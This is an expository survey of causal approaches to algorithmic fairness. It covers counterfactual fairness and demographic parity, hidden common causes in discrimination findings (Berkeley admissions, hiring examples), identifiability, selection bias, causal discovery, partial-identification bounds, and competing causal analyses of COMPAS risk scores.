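An analyst can check whether a predictor Ŷ satisfies demographic parity without any causal model. If X has no parents and its noise is independent of all the other noise, counterfactual fairness implies parity, and the proof takes one line:

P(Ŷ = y | x) = P(Ŷ_x = y | x) = P(Ŷ_x′ = y | x) = P(Ŷ_x′ = y | x′) = P(Ŷ = y | x′)

The first and last equalities hold because a person's actual prediction is the potential response under that person's actual value of X. The second is counterfactual fairness, averaged over everyone in group x. The third holds because potential responses do not depend on the noise of X and so are independent of X. It fails if X and the prediction have a common cause, so the rule that hires everyone from the prosperous region can be counterfactually fair and still favour the majority.

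In such models, a gap in the predictions proves that a predictor is not counterfactually fair, even if the analyst cannot calculate anyone's noise. The supplement to Kusner and colleagues' paper does require that the noise can be calculated, but Silva, a co-author, says the supplement was mainly about a less standard version of parity and should have been clearer.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, also prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. They claim a converse, that a predictor satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to be counterfactually fair. They treat the original prediction as the unrecorded background variable. Parity makes this variable independent of the protected attribute, and a predictor that outputs it doesn't change when the attribute changes.

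Silva objects that calling a number a background variable does not make it a cause of anything. His counterexample is the standardised score, which is how many standard deviations a person is above or below their group's average. It has the same distribution in every group, so it satisfies parity. The woman who scored 80 has a standardised score of 2. If ρ is 0.5, her expected standardised score as a man is (75 − 65)/10 = 1. The standardised score is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1.

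Silva is right that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness once the causal model is specified. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge an earlier proof of this but consider a different case, in which the analyst may choose the model. That freedom is a problem for regulators who want to use counterfactual fairness. A company that ranks applicants by standardised scores can adopt the model in which ρ is 1, and a regulator could not refute it even with unlimited data.

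Rosenblatt and Witter also repeated the law school experiment with two simple methods that aim only for parity. One standardises the biased grades within each of four groups defined by race and gender, then converts the results to the scale of the whole population. The other does the same with ranks.

| Predictor | Error | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, no fairness requirement | 0.881 | detected |
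| Kusner and colleagues, third level | 0.908 | detected |
| Standardised within groups | 0.919 | none detected |
| Ranked within groups | 0.921 | none detected |
| Kusner and colleagues, second level | 0.936 | none detected |

The residuals that the third-level predictor uses are uncorrelated with race and sex, but their distributions differ between the groups. If the noise is independent of race and sex, the residuals cannot be the noise, so the additive equations are wrong. Silva attributes such failures to a misspecified model rather than to the definition of counterfactual fairness.

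Among the predictors with no detectable difference between groups, the two simple methods were more accurate than the second-level model. They also keep people in their original order within each group, which Rosenblatt and Witter consider more transparent. Silva questions why a fair predictor should preserve an order that comes from possibly unfair labels.

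## How hidden common causes distort findings of discrimination

After the Berkeley article appeared in 1975, the statistician William Kruskal wrote to Peter Bickel that comparing men and women within departments did not clear the university of discrimination. An unrecorded factor might influence both where people apply and whether they are admitted. The noise terms for department and admission would then be dependent, and formulas that assume independent noise could indicate discrimination where there is none or fail to detect it where it is blatant.

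### Kruskal's letter to Bickel

Kruskal's example of such a factor was the applicant's state of residence. As Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) recount in *The Book of Why*, he imagined a university whose two departments admit every man from within the state and every woman from outside it, and reject everyone else. Applied to machismatics and social warfare, the departments that Bickel and colleagues had invented, the rule gives:

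| Department | In-state men (admitted) | Out-of-state men (rejected) | In-state women (rejected) | Out-of-state women (admitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machismatics | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Social warfare | 50 | 100 | 300 | 150 |

The admission rates are the same as in the original example, where both departments were fair, but here every applicant would have had the opposite result as a member of the other sex. Of the 1,200 applicants, the 650 who live in the state would get in only as men, and the other 550 only as women. So 54% would get in if all applicants were men, and 46% if all were women. Comparing men and women within each department shows no difference in admission rates.

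The rule is absurd, and the counts require 62% of the women and only 45% of the men to live in the state. But Kruskal only had to show that figures like Bickel's are compatible with open discrimination. He doubted that any study of existing records could clear a university of discrimination, though an experiment with invented application forms might.

Bickel asked in reply, "What do we mean by bias?" He also distinguished a department, which makes decisions, from residence, which is a criterion for a decision. This distinction explains why an investigator should look at departments, but it doesn't answer Kruskal, because the departments in his example also make the decisions.

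Pearl and Mackenzie attribute the problem to confusing conditioning on a mediator with holding it constant. Looking at just the applicants who chose science gives the same answer as assigning every applicant to science only if department choice and admission have no hidden common cause.

Kruskal called the problem "perhaps insoluble", and Pearl and Mackenzie say that causal diagrams have since solved it. They are right if residence is recorded, because the diagram shows that the analyst should adjust for it as well as for department. If residence isn't recorded, Kruskal's pessimism was largely justified. Bhadane and colleagues allow for a hidden common cause of department and admission, such as technical skills, and conclude that the data on Berkeley's six largest departments are not enough to determine whether the committees were fair.

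### A fair university that seems to penalise men

Kruskal's departments discriminate but look fair. The opposite mistake is just as easy to produce. Suppose half of all applicants are well prepared (H = 1) and half are not (H = 0), regardless of gender, and the records don't include preparation. The probabilities of choosing science and of gaining admission are:

- P(D = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4X + 0.4H
- P(Y = 1) = 0.2 + 0.6H

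Neither gender nor department appears in the second line, so neither has any effect on admission. The records would nevertheless show the following:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing science | 30% | 70% |
| Admission rate in science | 70.0% | 58.6% |
| Admission rate in the arts | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| Overall admission rate | 50% | 50% |

Women are 11.4 points ahead in both departments. The mediation formula therefore gives a direct effect of −11.4 points, as if committees penalised men, and an indirect effect of +11.4 points, as if men made up the loss by choosing the easier department. Both effects are actually zero. The total effect is also zero, and the analyst estimates it correctly because gender shares no hidden cause with any other variable.

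The error arises because department is a collider on the path gender → department ← preparation → admission. Gender and preparation are unrelated among all applicants, but they become related among people who chose the same department. A poorly prepared man chooses science with probability 0.5 and a poorly prepared woman with probability 0.1, so the women in science are a more select group:

| Share of applicants who are well prepared | Women | Men |
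|---|---|---|
| In science | 83.3% | 64.3% |
| In the arts | 35.7% | 16.7% |

The difference is 19 percentage points in each department. Good preparation raises the chance of admission by 0.6, so this difference produces an apparent penalty of 0.6 × 19 = 11.4 points. By the same reasoning, the committees would seem to favour men if well-prepared applicants avoided science instead.

If the committees instead favour men by 11.4 points in every department, men's admission rates rise to 70.0% in science and 41.4% in the arts, the same as women's. The overall rates are then 61.4% for men and 50% for women, and the mediation formula attributes the whole gap to department choice. An investigator using the formula would wrongly conclude that the committees do not discriminate.

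Barbara Burks, a graduate student at Stanford, described this kind of error in 1926. She was studying how much parents' intelligence affects their children's, and her colleagues usually held the family's social status constant. Burks objected that unmeasured causes might affect both social status and the child's intelligence, in which case holding status constant would distort the result. According to Pearl and Mackenzie, Ronald Fisher made the mistake in 1936, and statisticians were still making it eighty years later.

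### Which measure goes wrong

A hidden common cause can also affect the protected attribute itself. If the records in the hiring example omit region, an analyst who compares applicants with the same certificate status finds that majority applicants get offers 18 points more often. Employers' treatment of ethnicity accounts for 10 of these points, and region accounts for the other 8. The analyst counts all 18 as direct discrimination, and would find 8 points of direct discrimination even if employers ignored ethnicity. The estimate of the indirect effect through the certificate is still correct, at 6 points.

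Different hidden common causes distort different measures. The next table shows how adding one hidden common cause at a time affects the formulas from the hiring example, which adjust for Z and W. "Unsafe" means that the formula can give a wrong answer however much data the analyst has.

| Hidden common cause of | Possible example | Total effect | Direct part | Indirect part | Spurious part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
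| X and Z | an old migration that shaped both ethnicity and region | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| X and W | family origin, if it affects both ethnicity and access to training | unsafe | correct | unsafe | unsafe |
| X and Y | region, if the records omit it | unsafe | unsafe | correct in special cases | unsafe |
| W and Y | diligence, if it helps people both earn certificates and impress employers | correct | unsafe | unsafe | correct |

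The three parts still add up to the observed gap in every row, so their errors must sum to zero. With a hidden common cause of W and Y, as in the preparation example, the errors in the direct and indirect parts cancel. With a hidden common cause of X and W, the direct part is still correct because it compares offers to people with the same region and certificate status, and nothing hidden affects the offers. But the analyst can't tell how much of the remaining gap is indirect and how much is spurious.

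The special cases in the third row are those where the mediator has the same effect on everyone. In the hiring example, a certificate raises an applicant's chance by 30 percentage points in both regions, so the indirect part is still correct when region is omitted. If certificates counted for more in prosperous regions, the indirect part could be wrong too.

Plecko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model permits only the hidden common cause in the first row. It assumes that there is no hidden common cause of X and W, X and Y, W and Y, Z and W, or Z and Y. Bhadane and colleagues point out that earlier fairness models allow only hidden causes that affect the protected attribute. In the Berkeley case, the plausible hidden cause affects department and admission, so the standard fairness model excludes it.

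How reasonable the five assumptions are depends largely on who or what makes the decision. If Y is the output of a computer program and the analyst has a record of all its inputs, hidden variables can affect Y only through those inputs, so they cannot distort the direct part. But an admissions committee that reads essays and holds interviews responds to many things that no dataset contains. Analysts of human decisions therefore need a much stronger argument for the standard fairness model than analysts of such programs do.

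### When an effect can still be computed

An analyst can sometimes compute an effect despite a hidden common cause. An effect is identifiable if the available data and the causal diagram determine it uniquely. To show that an effect is not identifiable, one needs two models that fit the diagram and the data but give the effect different values.

The bow graph is the simplest diagram in which a hidden common cause can distort a finding of discrimination. It has an arrow X → Y, for the effect of ethnicity on job offers, and a bidirected edge X ↔ Y, for a hidden cause of both. Suppose 52% of the majority and 28% of the minority get offers. In one model, there is no hidden cause and employers favour the majority by 24 percentage points. In another, employers ignore ethnicity, but a hidden factor determines both which group people belong to and whether their chance of an offer is 52% or 28%. Both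 models produce the same data, so the data alone can't show whether the effect of ethnicity is 24 points or zero.

For the same reason, the direct effect in the preparation example is not identifiable. Committees that ignored preparation and penalised men by 11.4 points would produce the same admission rates as the fair ones. Randomly assigning applicants to departments would distinguish the two kinds of committee, because the fair committees would then admit 50% of each sex in both departments.

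Sometimes a mediator makes the effect of X on Y identifiable even though X and Y have a hidden common cause. In Pearl's standard example, smoking causes tar deposits in the lungs, the tar causes cancer, and a hidden genetic factor may influence both smoking and cancer. Pearl calls this the front-door case. It requires that X affect Y only through the mediator, and that the mediator share no hidden cause with X or Y.

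Suppose employers in the hiring example ignore ethnicity, and the records contain ethnicity, certificates and offers but not region. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the effect of ethnicity on certificates. This is just the observed difference, 60% − 40% = 20 points, because the two have no common cause.
2. Find the effect of certificates on offers by comparing people of the same ethnicity. Region is related to certificates only through ethnicity, so this comparison removes its influence and gives 30 points.
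3. Combine the two: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

In general notation:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | x′, w)·P(x′)

The formula gives offer rates of 38% for the majority and 32% for the minority, a gap of 6 points. The observed gap in this version is 14 points, so the analyst correctly attributes the other 8 to region without data on region.

However, the front-door case assumes that employers do not respond to ethnicity directly, and whether they do is the main question in an investigation of discrimination. If employers in fact directly favour the majority by 10 points, the total effect is 16 points, but the formula still returns 6. The analyst would then attribute the remaining 18 points of the 24-point gap to region, although 10 of them are due to direct discrimination.

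Jin Tian and Pearl found a test in 2002 that covers all these cases. The effect of X on all the other variables together is identifiable exactly when no path of bidirected edges connects X to one of its children, the variables that X has an arrow to. Applied to the examples:

- In the bow graph, a bidirected edge connects X to its child Y, so the effect is not identifiable.
- In the front-door case, the only child of X is W, and the bidirected edge goes to Y, so the effect is identifiable.
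- In the preparation example, the only bidirected edge connects department and admission. None touches gender, so the effect of gender is identifiable.
- If X ↔ Z and Z ↔ Y are both present, they form a path from X to its child Y. The effect is not identifiable even though X and Y have no hidden cause in common.

The last example shows why the standard fairness model, which allows a hidden common cause of X and Z, has to exclude a hidden common cause of Z and Y. If both existed, region would be a collider between them, and adjusting for it would create the same kind of error as adjusting for department does in the preparation example.

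Tian and Pearl's test can be too strict for an analyst who cares about only one outcome. Suppose ethnicity affects membership of a trade association, the two share a hidden cause, and membership does not influence job offers. The diagram fails the test, but the effect of ethnicity on offers may still be identifiable. In 2006, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, and independently Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta, proved that algorithms for such problems are complete, meaning that for any diagram they either return a formula for the effect or show that none exists. An analyst can also derive the formulas by hand with the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for rewriting interventional probabilities, for which Bareinboim and colleagues give a new proof.

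These results apply to interventional quantities. Direct and indirect effects are counterfactual and require stronger assumptions to identify, which is why the total effect in the preparation example is identifiable but its two parts are not. The algorithms also assume that the diagram is correct. If the analyst has left out a bidirected edge, the algorithms will return a formula for an effect that the data cannot determine.

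### Who gets into the data

Selection into the data can also make noise terms dependent, as it does for the college that admits strong students and strong athletes. Police records have the same problem because they include only people the police stopped. Suppose that in each of two groups, 10% of people carry drugs, but 30% of those who look nervous do. If officers stop members of one group only when they look nervous and members of the other at random, the records will show drugs on 30% of the people stopped in the first group and 10% of those stopped in the second.

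*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* describes two causal diagrams that cannot be distinguished using police records. In the first, race affects drug possession, and selection into the records plays no role. In the second, race does not affect drug possession, but a hidden variable does, and both race and the hidden variable affect who enters the records. A police force that assumes the first diagram may use its records to justify stopping one group more often.

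The outcome can also influence who enters the data. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives the example of a hypothetical study of whether employers discriminate by political belief, based mainly on trade union records. Liberals are more likely to join a union, and so are people who have found a job. The conservatives in the records are therefore mostly there because they were hired, while many of the liberals are there only because of their beliefs. As a result, employers seem to prefer conservatives even if they ignore politics when hiring.

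*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) argues that selection undermines most of the models that researchers use for counterfactual fairness. These models usually assume that noise is independent and that the protected attribute shares no common cause with any other variable. Together, these assumptions imply ignorability, which means that, on average, the men in the data would have looked exactly like the women if they had been born female. A list of law school applicants doesn't guarantee this similarity between groups the way a randomised trial does.

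The main example is the law school data that Kusner and colleagues used. Ignorability implies that every man who applied would also have gone to college, taken the LSAT and applied if he had been born a woman. This is doubtful if society discourages women from careers in law, and it would plainly be false for the 1950s.

In a second example, the assumption of independent noise is unfair to an applicant. Someone who earns good enough grades to apply despite a disability that halves the hours they can study would probably have been an outstanding candidate without it. A model with independent noise matches typical applicants with the disability to typical applicants without it, so it treats this person as average.

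Fawkes and colleagues list three situations in which an analyst could still defend independent noise:

- The data cover the whole population, as in a census.
- Selection into the data is random, or at least does not depend on the protected attribute and the recorded features in a way that links them.
- Selection does depend on them, but the influences happen to balance exactly.

They also derive a test that can rule the assumption out, and apply it to the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records often used to study sex and income. Women are about 0.475 times as likely as men to be in the dataset. For selection not to distort the counterfactuals, this ratio must hold for every combination of features, so that a woman's chance of inclusion is 0.475 times the chance she would have had as a man, and never more than 0.475. But the dataset includes everyone in the census sample who meets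 fixed conditions, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100, so women who meet them are certain to be included. Therefore no model with independent noise and no causes of sex can give the right counterfactuals for these data. Chiappa, and Nabi and Shpitser, had used the dataset in experiments on path-specific fairness that rely on independent noise.

The argument assumes that sex at birth is close to random in the general population. Fawkes and colleagues consider this a fair approximation for sex but not for race, because a child's race at birth is related to the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Ignorability is therefore implausible for race even before any selection.

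An analyst could try to avoid the difficulty by asking what would have happened if an applicant's sex had been different only at the moment of application. The analyst then doesn't need to know who would have applied. But grades and test scores are set before that moment, so they should stay the same, and the question covers only the direct effect of sex.

### Diagrams learned from data

Most causal measures of fairness need a diagram, and analysts who don't trust their own knowledge sometimes find one with an algorithm, commonly PC, FCI or GES. PC and FCI test which variables are independent, with and without conditioning on others, and keep the diagrams that fit. GES searches for the diagram with the best balance of fit and simplicity. PC and GES assume no hidden common causes, whereas FCI allows for them. All three often leave the direction of some arrows undecided because several diagrams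 imply the same independences.

Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, ran causal discovery algorithms on records of 5,915 defendants from the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute and violent reoffending as the outcome. The estimated total effect of race was 12.5 percentage points if race affects age and sex, and 5.0 points if age and sex are confounders. The graphs produced by PC and FCI had an arrow from race to reoffending, but the GES graph did not, which set the direct effect to zero by construction.

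The indirect effect through age and sex even changed sign. PC left the direction of the arrow between race and age open, and the effect was 9.6 points against Black defendants when race affected both variables, but 6.4 points in their favour when the arrow ran from age to race. Background knowledge rules out an arrow from race to age, since race doesn't change a person's age. Plecko and Bareinboim treat both age and sex as confounders, which corresponds to the smallest of the total effects.

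*Causal Discovery for Fairness* reports similar results for the Adult data. PC and FCI produced the same diagram with two arrows undecided, and the estimated indirect discrimination against women ranged from −0.3 to 18.4 points depending on how the researchers drew them. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compares a benchmark diagram for heart failure data with one that FCI produced. Under the FCI diagram, every variable except one, a measure of how well the heart pumps, moved from the indirect part to the spurious part. The direct effect changed sign and shrank to about a tenth of its size.

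A missing arrow in a learned diagram is also weaker evidence than a missing arrow that an expert has argued for. *Causal Humility* (2026) recommends distinguishing three results: the algorithm found a directed path from the protected attribute to the outcome, it found none, or it could not determine the directions of the arrows. A finding of "no path from race under this specification" doesn't mean that race has no effect.

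The preparation example shows how the PC algorithm can go wrong even with unlimited data. When the committees are fair, gender and admission are independent overall but dependent within departments. From this pattern, PC would infer that both gender and admission affect department choice. Admission comes after the choice, so an attentive analyst would notice the mistake and suspect a hidden common cause.

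When the committees favour men by 11.4 points, there is no such warning. Gender and admission are dependent overall but independent within departments. Given the order of events, PC would return gender → department → admission, which is the diagram of a university that doesn't discriminate. FCI allows for hidden causes, but it would also leave out the arrow from gender to admission. Both algorithms assume that influences never cancel exactly, but here they do. An exact cancellation would be a rare coincidence, but in a sample of a few thousand applicants, a near cancellation looks the same as an exact one.

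## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when hidden common causes are allowed

When a hidden common cause makes an effect impossible to identify, the data still rule out some of the effect's possible values. Analysts can calculate bounds on the values that remain. They can also run a sensitivity analysis, which assumes a limit on the strength of the hidden cause and shows how strong it would have to be to overturn a finding.

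### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose half of a university's applicants are men, the university admits 59% of the men and 45% of the women, and something unrecorded may be related to both gender and admission. (For gender, such a dependence would most likely come from selection into the data.) The total effect compares two rates, and each of them is half known. If everyone were a man, the actual men would still get in at a rate of 59%, but the rate for the actual women, q1, could be anything from 0 to 1. The same is true of q0, the rate at which the actual men would get in as women:

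- P(y | do(x1)) = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5·q1, which is between 0.295 and 0.795
- P(y | do(x0)) = 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5·q0, which is between 0.225 and 0.725

The total effect is therefore 0.07 + 0.5·q1 − 0.5·q0. It is −0.43 if no woman would get in as a man and every man would get in as a woman, and 0.57 in the opposite case.

The interval is 1 wide for any data. In general, the total effect is

P(x1, y) − P(x0, y) + P(x0)·q1 − P(x1)·q0

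Raising q1 from 0 to 1 adds P(x0) to the effect, and lowering q0 from 1 to 0 adds P(x1). These probabilities sum to 1, so the range of possible effects has width 1. This is half the width of the range without any data, which runs from −1 to 1.

The interval also always includes zero. Its upper limit is the share of applicants who are admitted men or rejected women, here 0.295 + 0.275 = 0.57, and its lower limit is minus the share who are rejected men or admitted women. Neither share can be negative, so an analyst who allows any hidden common cause of X and Y can't prove from these data that X has an effect, however large the gap is. Assuming that no applicant would be admitted as a woman but rejected as a man rules out negative values, but the effect could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.57.

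### Response types and linear programming

Bounds are difficult to derive by hand when there are more variables. Alexander Balke and Pearl found a general method in 1994, based on the fact that noise matters only through the response it produces. With two genders and two decisions, there are only four possible responses, however many factors an applicant's noise includes: the applicant is admitted as either gender, only as a man, only as a woman, or as neither. An analyst can therefore replace any noise with these four response types.

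Each observed group can contain two of the types:

| Observed group | Share of applicants | Possible types |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted men | 29.5% | only as a man, or either way |
| Rejected men | 20.5% | only as a woman, or neither way |
| Admitted women | 22.5% | only as a woman, or either way |
| Rejected women | 27.5% | only as a man, or neither way |

The total effect is the share of applicants who would get in only as men minus the share who would get in only as women. It is largest if all admitted men and all rejected women would get in only as men and nobody would get in only as women, which gives 29.5% + 27.5% = 57%.

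Both the effect and the observed shares are sums of the unknown shares of each type. Finding the largest or smallest effect that fits the data is therefore a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve exactly. The main obstacle is the number of types. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents has 2⁸ = 256 response types, and the hiring example has 8,192 combinations of types across its four variables.

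Wu and colleagues applied the method to a measure they call path-specific counterfactual fairness. The analyst chooses a set of paths and a group of people with certain recorded features, then asks how changing X along those paths would change the group's outcomes. The measure is the total effect when it includes every path and the group is unrestricted. When it includes every path and the group is defined by all recorded features, counterfactual fairness requires it to be zero. The analyst also sets a tolerance, which was 0.1 in their experiments. A decision is fair if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, unfair if the whole interval lies beyond it on one side, and undetermined otherwise.

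They tested the bounds on invented data with four yes-or-no variables and a hidden common cause, so that they could calculate the true effects:

| Group | Lower bound | Upper bound | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −0.56 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| 3 | −0.51 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 4 | −0.46 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

Every interval is exactly 1 wide, which means the data placed no limit on the counterfactual rate. For example, if a group's actual rate is 0.45 and its counterfactual rate could be anything from 0 to 1, the effect lies between −0.45 and 0.55. Wu and colleagues take the result as validation because every true effect lies within its bounds, but bounds this wide could hardly have excluded it. For all four groups, the bounds also leave open whether the effect exceeds the tolerance, even though the true effect does exceed it in the first group.

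The method is much more useful when the noise terms are independent and the difficulty has another source, such as a mediator that must take two values at once. In a second synthetic dataset of this kind, the bounds on one path-specific effect were 0.177 and 0.184, and the true value was 0.179. An earlier method gave bounds of −0.26 and 0.27. On the Adult census data, the new bounds show a fairness violation in four of eight groups and fairness in one, and are inconclusive for the other three. However, the selection problems in those data make it doubtful that the noise terms are independent, and the intervals would be wider without that assumption.

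### Sampling models that fit the data

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, replace linear programming with random sampling. The FCI algorithm first proposes diagrams, and the analyst rejects those that conflict with background knowledge. For each remaining diagram, a computer then generates thousands of complete models:

1. Give each hidden variable a fixed number of states with equal probabilities, and start with random functions.
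2. For each person in the data, draw hidden states that could have produced that person's record.
3. Rebuild the functions so that these states produce the recorded values.
4. Count how often each state occurs, and draw new probabilities for the states based on the counts.
5. Calculate the fairness measure in the resulting model, then return to step 2.

The researchers discarded the first 2,000 rounds, in which the starting values still matter, and kept the next 4,000. Cutting off the top and bottom 2.5% of those results gives a 95% interval.

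The method needs a limit on the number of hidden states, since real noise could have infinitely many. Rho and colleagues prove that a small number is enough to cover every possible answer. To calculate the limit, the analyst multiplies the numbers of possible values of the variables in the hidden variable's c-component and their parents, then adds one. For four yes-or-no variables, this gives 2⁴ + 1 = 17. Sixteen states can reproduce any distribution of the four variables, and the extra one lets the model match the fairness measure too.

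Bounds contain every value that fits the data, while the 95% interval leaves out values that the sampler rarely produces. How often the sampler produces a value depends partly on its starting assumptions about the hidden variables. In the admissions example, treating q1 and q0 as independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 gives a 95% interval of about −0.32 to 0.46 for the total effect, while the bounds are −0.43 and 0.57. A million more applicants would not change the interval or the bounds if the admission rates stayed the same, so the interval is narrower because of an assumption about q1 and q0 that nobody can check. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the bounds.

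The simulation used 50,000 invented records with four yes-or-no variables. The true direct, indirect and spurious effects all fell within the 95% intervals. This is a weak test because it used a single dataset, generated by a model with no hidden common causes. The sampler allowed for such causes, but the simulation doesn't show how well it performs when they exist.

### Race, age and sex in the COMPAS scores

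The same researchers applied the method to the COMPAS scores from Broward County. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had received high-risk scores, compared with 23% of White ones. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black and 48% of White defendants had received low-risk scores. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed that the program was biased.

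Rho and colleagues reduced each variable to two values. Race is African-American or other, age is over or under 30, and a high score is above 5 on a scale of 1 to 10. The other variables are the degree of the charge and whether the defendant had more than two earlier offences. With x1 for African-American, over 30 or male, they split the gap in high scores as follows:

gap = SE_{x0,x1}(y) + IE_{x0,x1}(y | x1) − DE_{x1,x0}(y | x1)

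| Attribute | DE_{x1,x0}(y \| x1) | IE_{x0,x1}(y \| x1) | SE_{x0,x1}(y) | Gap in the sampled models | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 0 | 0.235 to 0.277 | 0.235 to 0.277 | 0.254 |
| Age | 0.033 to 0.451 | −0.111 to −0.035 | −0.261 to 0.316 | −0.340 to −0.141 | −0.202 |
| Sex | 0 | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 | 0.007 to 0.087 | 0.063 |

The direct effect of age is positive because it describes a move from over 30 to under 30. Treating older defendants as young would raise their chance of a high score by 3 to 45 percentage points. The spurious effect of age could have either sign, and its interval is 58 points wide. (The article's text gives 42 points, which doesn't match its table.) The indirect and spurious effects of sex could each be positive, negative or zero.

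The diagram almost entirely determines the result for race, even though that result looks far more precise. FCI and the researchers' background assumptions produced a diagram with no path of arrows from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by construction and the whole 25-point gap is spurious. Since the spurious effect equals the observed gap, its interval reflects only how closely the sampled models reproduce that gap and does not allow for the possibility that race affects the score.

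Rho and colleagues also describe the 25 points as the increase in a person's chance of a high score if that person had been African-American. But in their diagram, changing someone's race would have no effect, so the 25 points are a difference between different people.

The results for age are also doubtful, because the observed gap varies by 20 points across the sampled models. The gap is a simple difference between two rates, so thousands of records should determine it to within a few points. The sampler also failed to converge for some groups. For defendants under 30 with more than two earlier offences, it estimated that being over 30 would raise the chance of a high score, by 3 to 37 points for those charged with a misdemeanour. This could be consistent with the table, which concerns defendants over 30, but it would be strange for a risk score to treat age this way.

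### A different diagram for the same scores

Plecko and Bareinboim, in *COMPAS Analysis*, use the standard fairness model, with age and sex as confounders and earlier offences and the charge as mediators. Their two racial groups are White defendants and everyone else:

| | Majority | Minority | Gap, in points | Direct part | Indirect part | Spurious part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 39.4% | 48.0% | 8.6 | 1.5 ± 1.8 | 4 ± 0.8 | 3 ± 1.4 |
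| Predicted to reoffend | 34.8% | 51.7% | 16.9 | 5.5 ± 1.75 | 7.5 ± 1.2 | 3 ± 1.5 |
| Predicted to reoffend, among those who did not | 23.5% | 37.7% | 14.2 | 6.8 ± 2 | 5 ± 1.3 | 3 ± 2 |

The parts are rounded, so they do not add up exactly. (Plecko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* gives a 9-point gap for the predictions, which matches the gap in actual reoffending here.) Race has no statistically significant direct effect on reoffending, but it has one on the predictions. *Mind the Gap* (2024) and *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) report the same contrast, but they use the same data and kind of diagram, so they are not independent confirmation. In *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), age accounts for about 85% of the spurious effect on reoffending, and sex for the rest.

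*Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) notes that race was not an input to COMPAS, and that the program used more information about defendants than the Broward County records contain. The 5.5-point direct effect that Plecko and Bareinboim report must therefore come from unrecorded inputs that are related to race. It is "direct" only in the sense that it bypasses the recorded mediators, so it doesn't support their conclusion that Northpointe discriminated purely on the basis of race and not of features related to race. Nabi and Shpitser's estimate that race directly multiplies the measure of risk by 2.1, where 1 would mean no effect, should be read the same way.

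Some of the difference between the two analyses comes from how they group defendants and which variables they include, but most of it comes from the diagrams:

| | Rho and colleagues | Plecko and Bareinboim |
|---|---|---|
| Racial groups | African-American and other | White and other |
| Arrow from race to the score | no | yes |
| Arrow from race to earlier offences | no | yes |
| Hidden common cause of race and the score | allowed | excluded |
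| Gap in high-risk predictions | 25 points | 17 points |
| Direct and indirect parts | 0 | about 13 points |

An association between race and earlier offences counts as indirect if race affects policing and conviction, and as spurious if something else influences both race and earlier offences. The records look the same in either case. FCI's diagram fitting the data is not evidence against the standard fairness model, because that model can fit any data.

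Given background knowledge, the diagram without arrows is harder to defend, because it assumes that race affected none of the unrecorded inputs to COMPAS, which describe defendants' lives. But Plecko and Bareinboim's assumption that race and the score have no hidden common cause is also strong. A family's circumstances before a child's birth could be related to the child's race and later influence those inputs.

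An analyst who makes neither assumption must allow both an arrow and a hidden common cause between race and the score. The program labelled 51.7% of minority defendants high-risk. Without further assumptions, the share it would have labelled high-risk had they been White could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the total effect of race on these defendants is between −48 and 52 percentage points.

The diagram also matters for anyone who wants to replace the scores. Plecko and Bareinboim used the COMPAS data to try three standard methods for closing the gap between groups. All three substantially reduced the gap, but under the assumed diagram the new predictions still had direct, indirect and spurious effects, which partly cancelled out.

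### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis covers the cases most analysts consider realistic, in which hidden common causes may exist but have limited strength. One approach is to let the noise terms be correlated and see how the result changes with the correlation.

Suppose men average 65 on a test and women 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. Interviewers then give each applicant a mark. A regression shows that men get 2 more points than women with the same test score, that each test point is worth 0.4 points, and that the residuals have a standard deviation of 8. If the noise in test scores is independent of the noise in marks, the direct effect of gender is 2 points. If the two are correlated, the regression gets the value of a test point wrong, and the direct effect absorbs the error:

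| Correlation between the noise terms | Effect of one test point | Direct effect of gender |
|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 4 |

A trait could explain the finding away only if it helped people in tests, harmed them in interviews, and had considerable influence. A trait that helps with both, as diligence probably does, would make the regression understate the direct effect. The analyst cannot estimate the correlation from the data, but people who know the selection process can discuss which values are plausible.

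In 2019, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues studied how sensitive counterfactual fairness is to hidden causes. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that this work is limited to models with additive noise, and that it allows the recorded features to share hidden causes with each other but not with the protected attribute.

Schröder and colleagues instead build on models with a sensitivity parameter Γ. In the simplest version, knowing the hidden factor can change the odds that a person belongs to a particular group by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, the hidden factor is unrelated to group membership. If Γ is 2 and there are equal numbers of men and women, knowing the factor could move the probability that someone is a man from 50% to anywhere between 33% and 67%.

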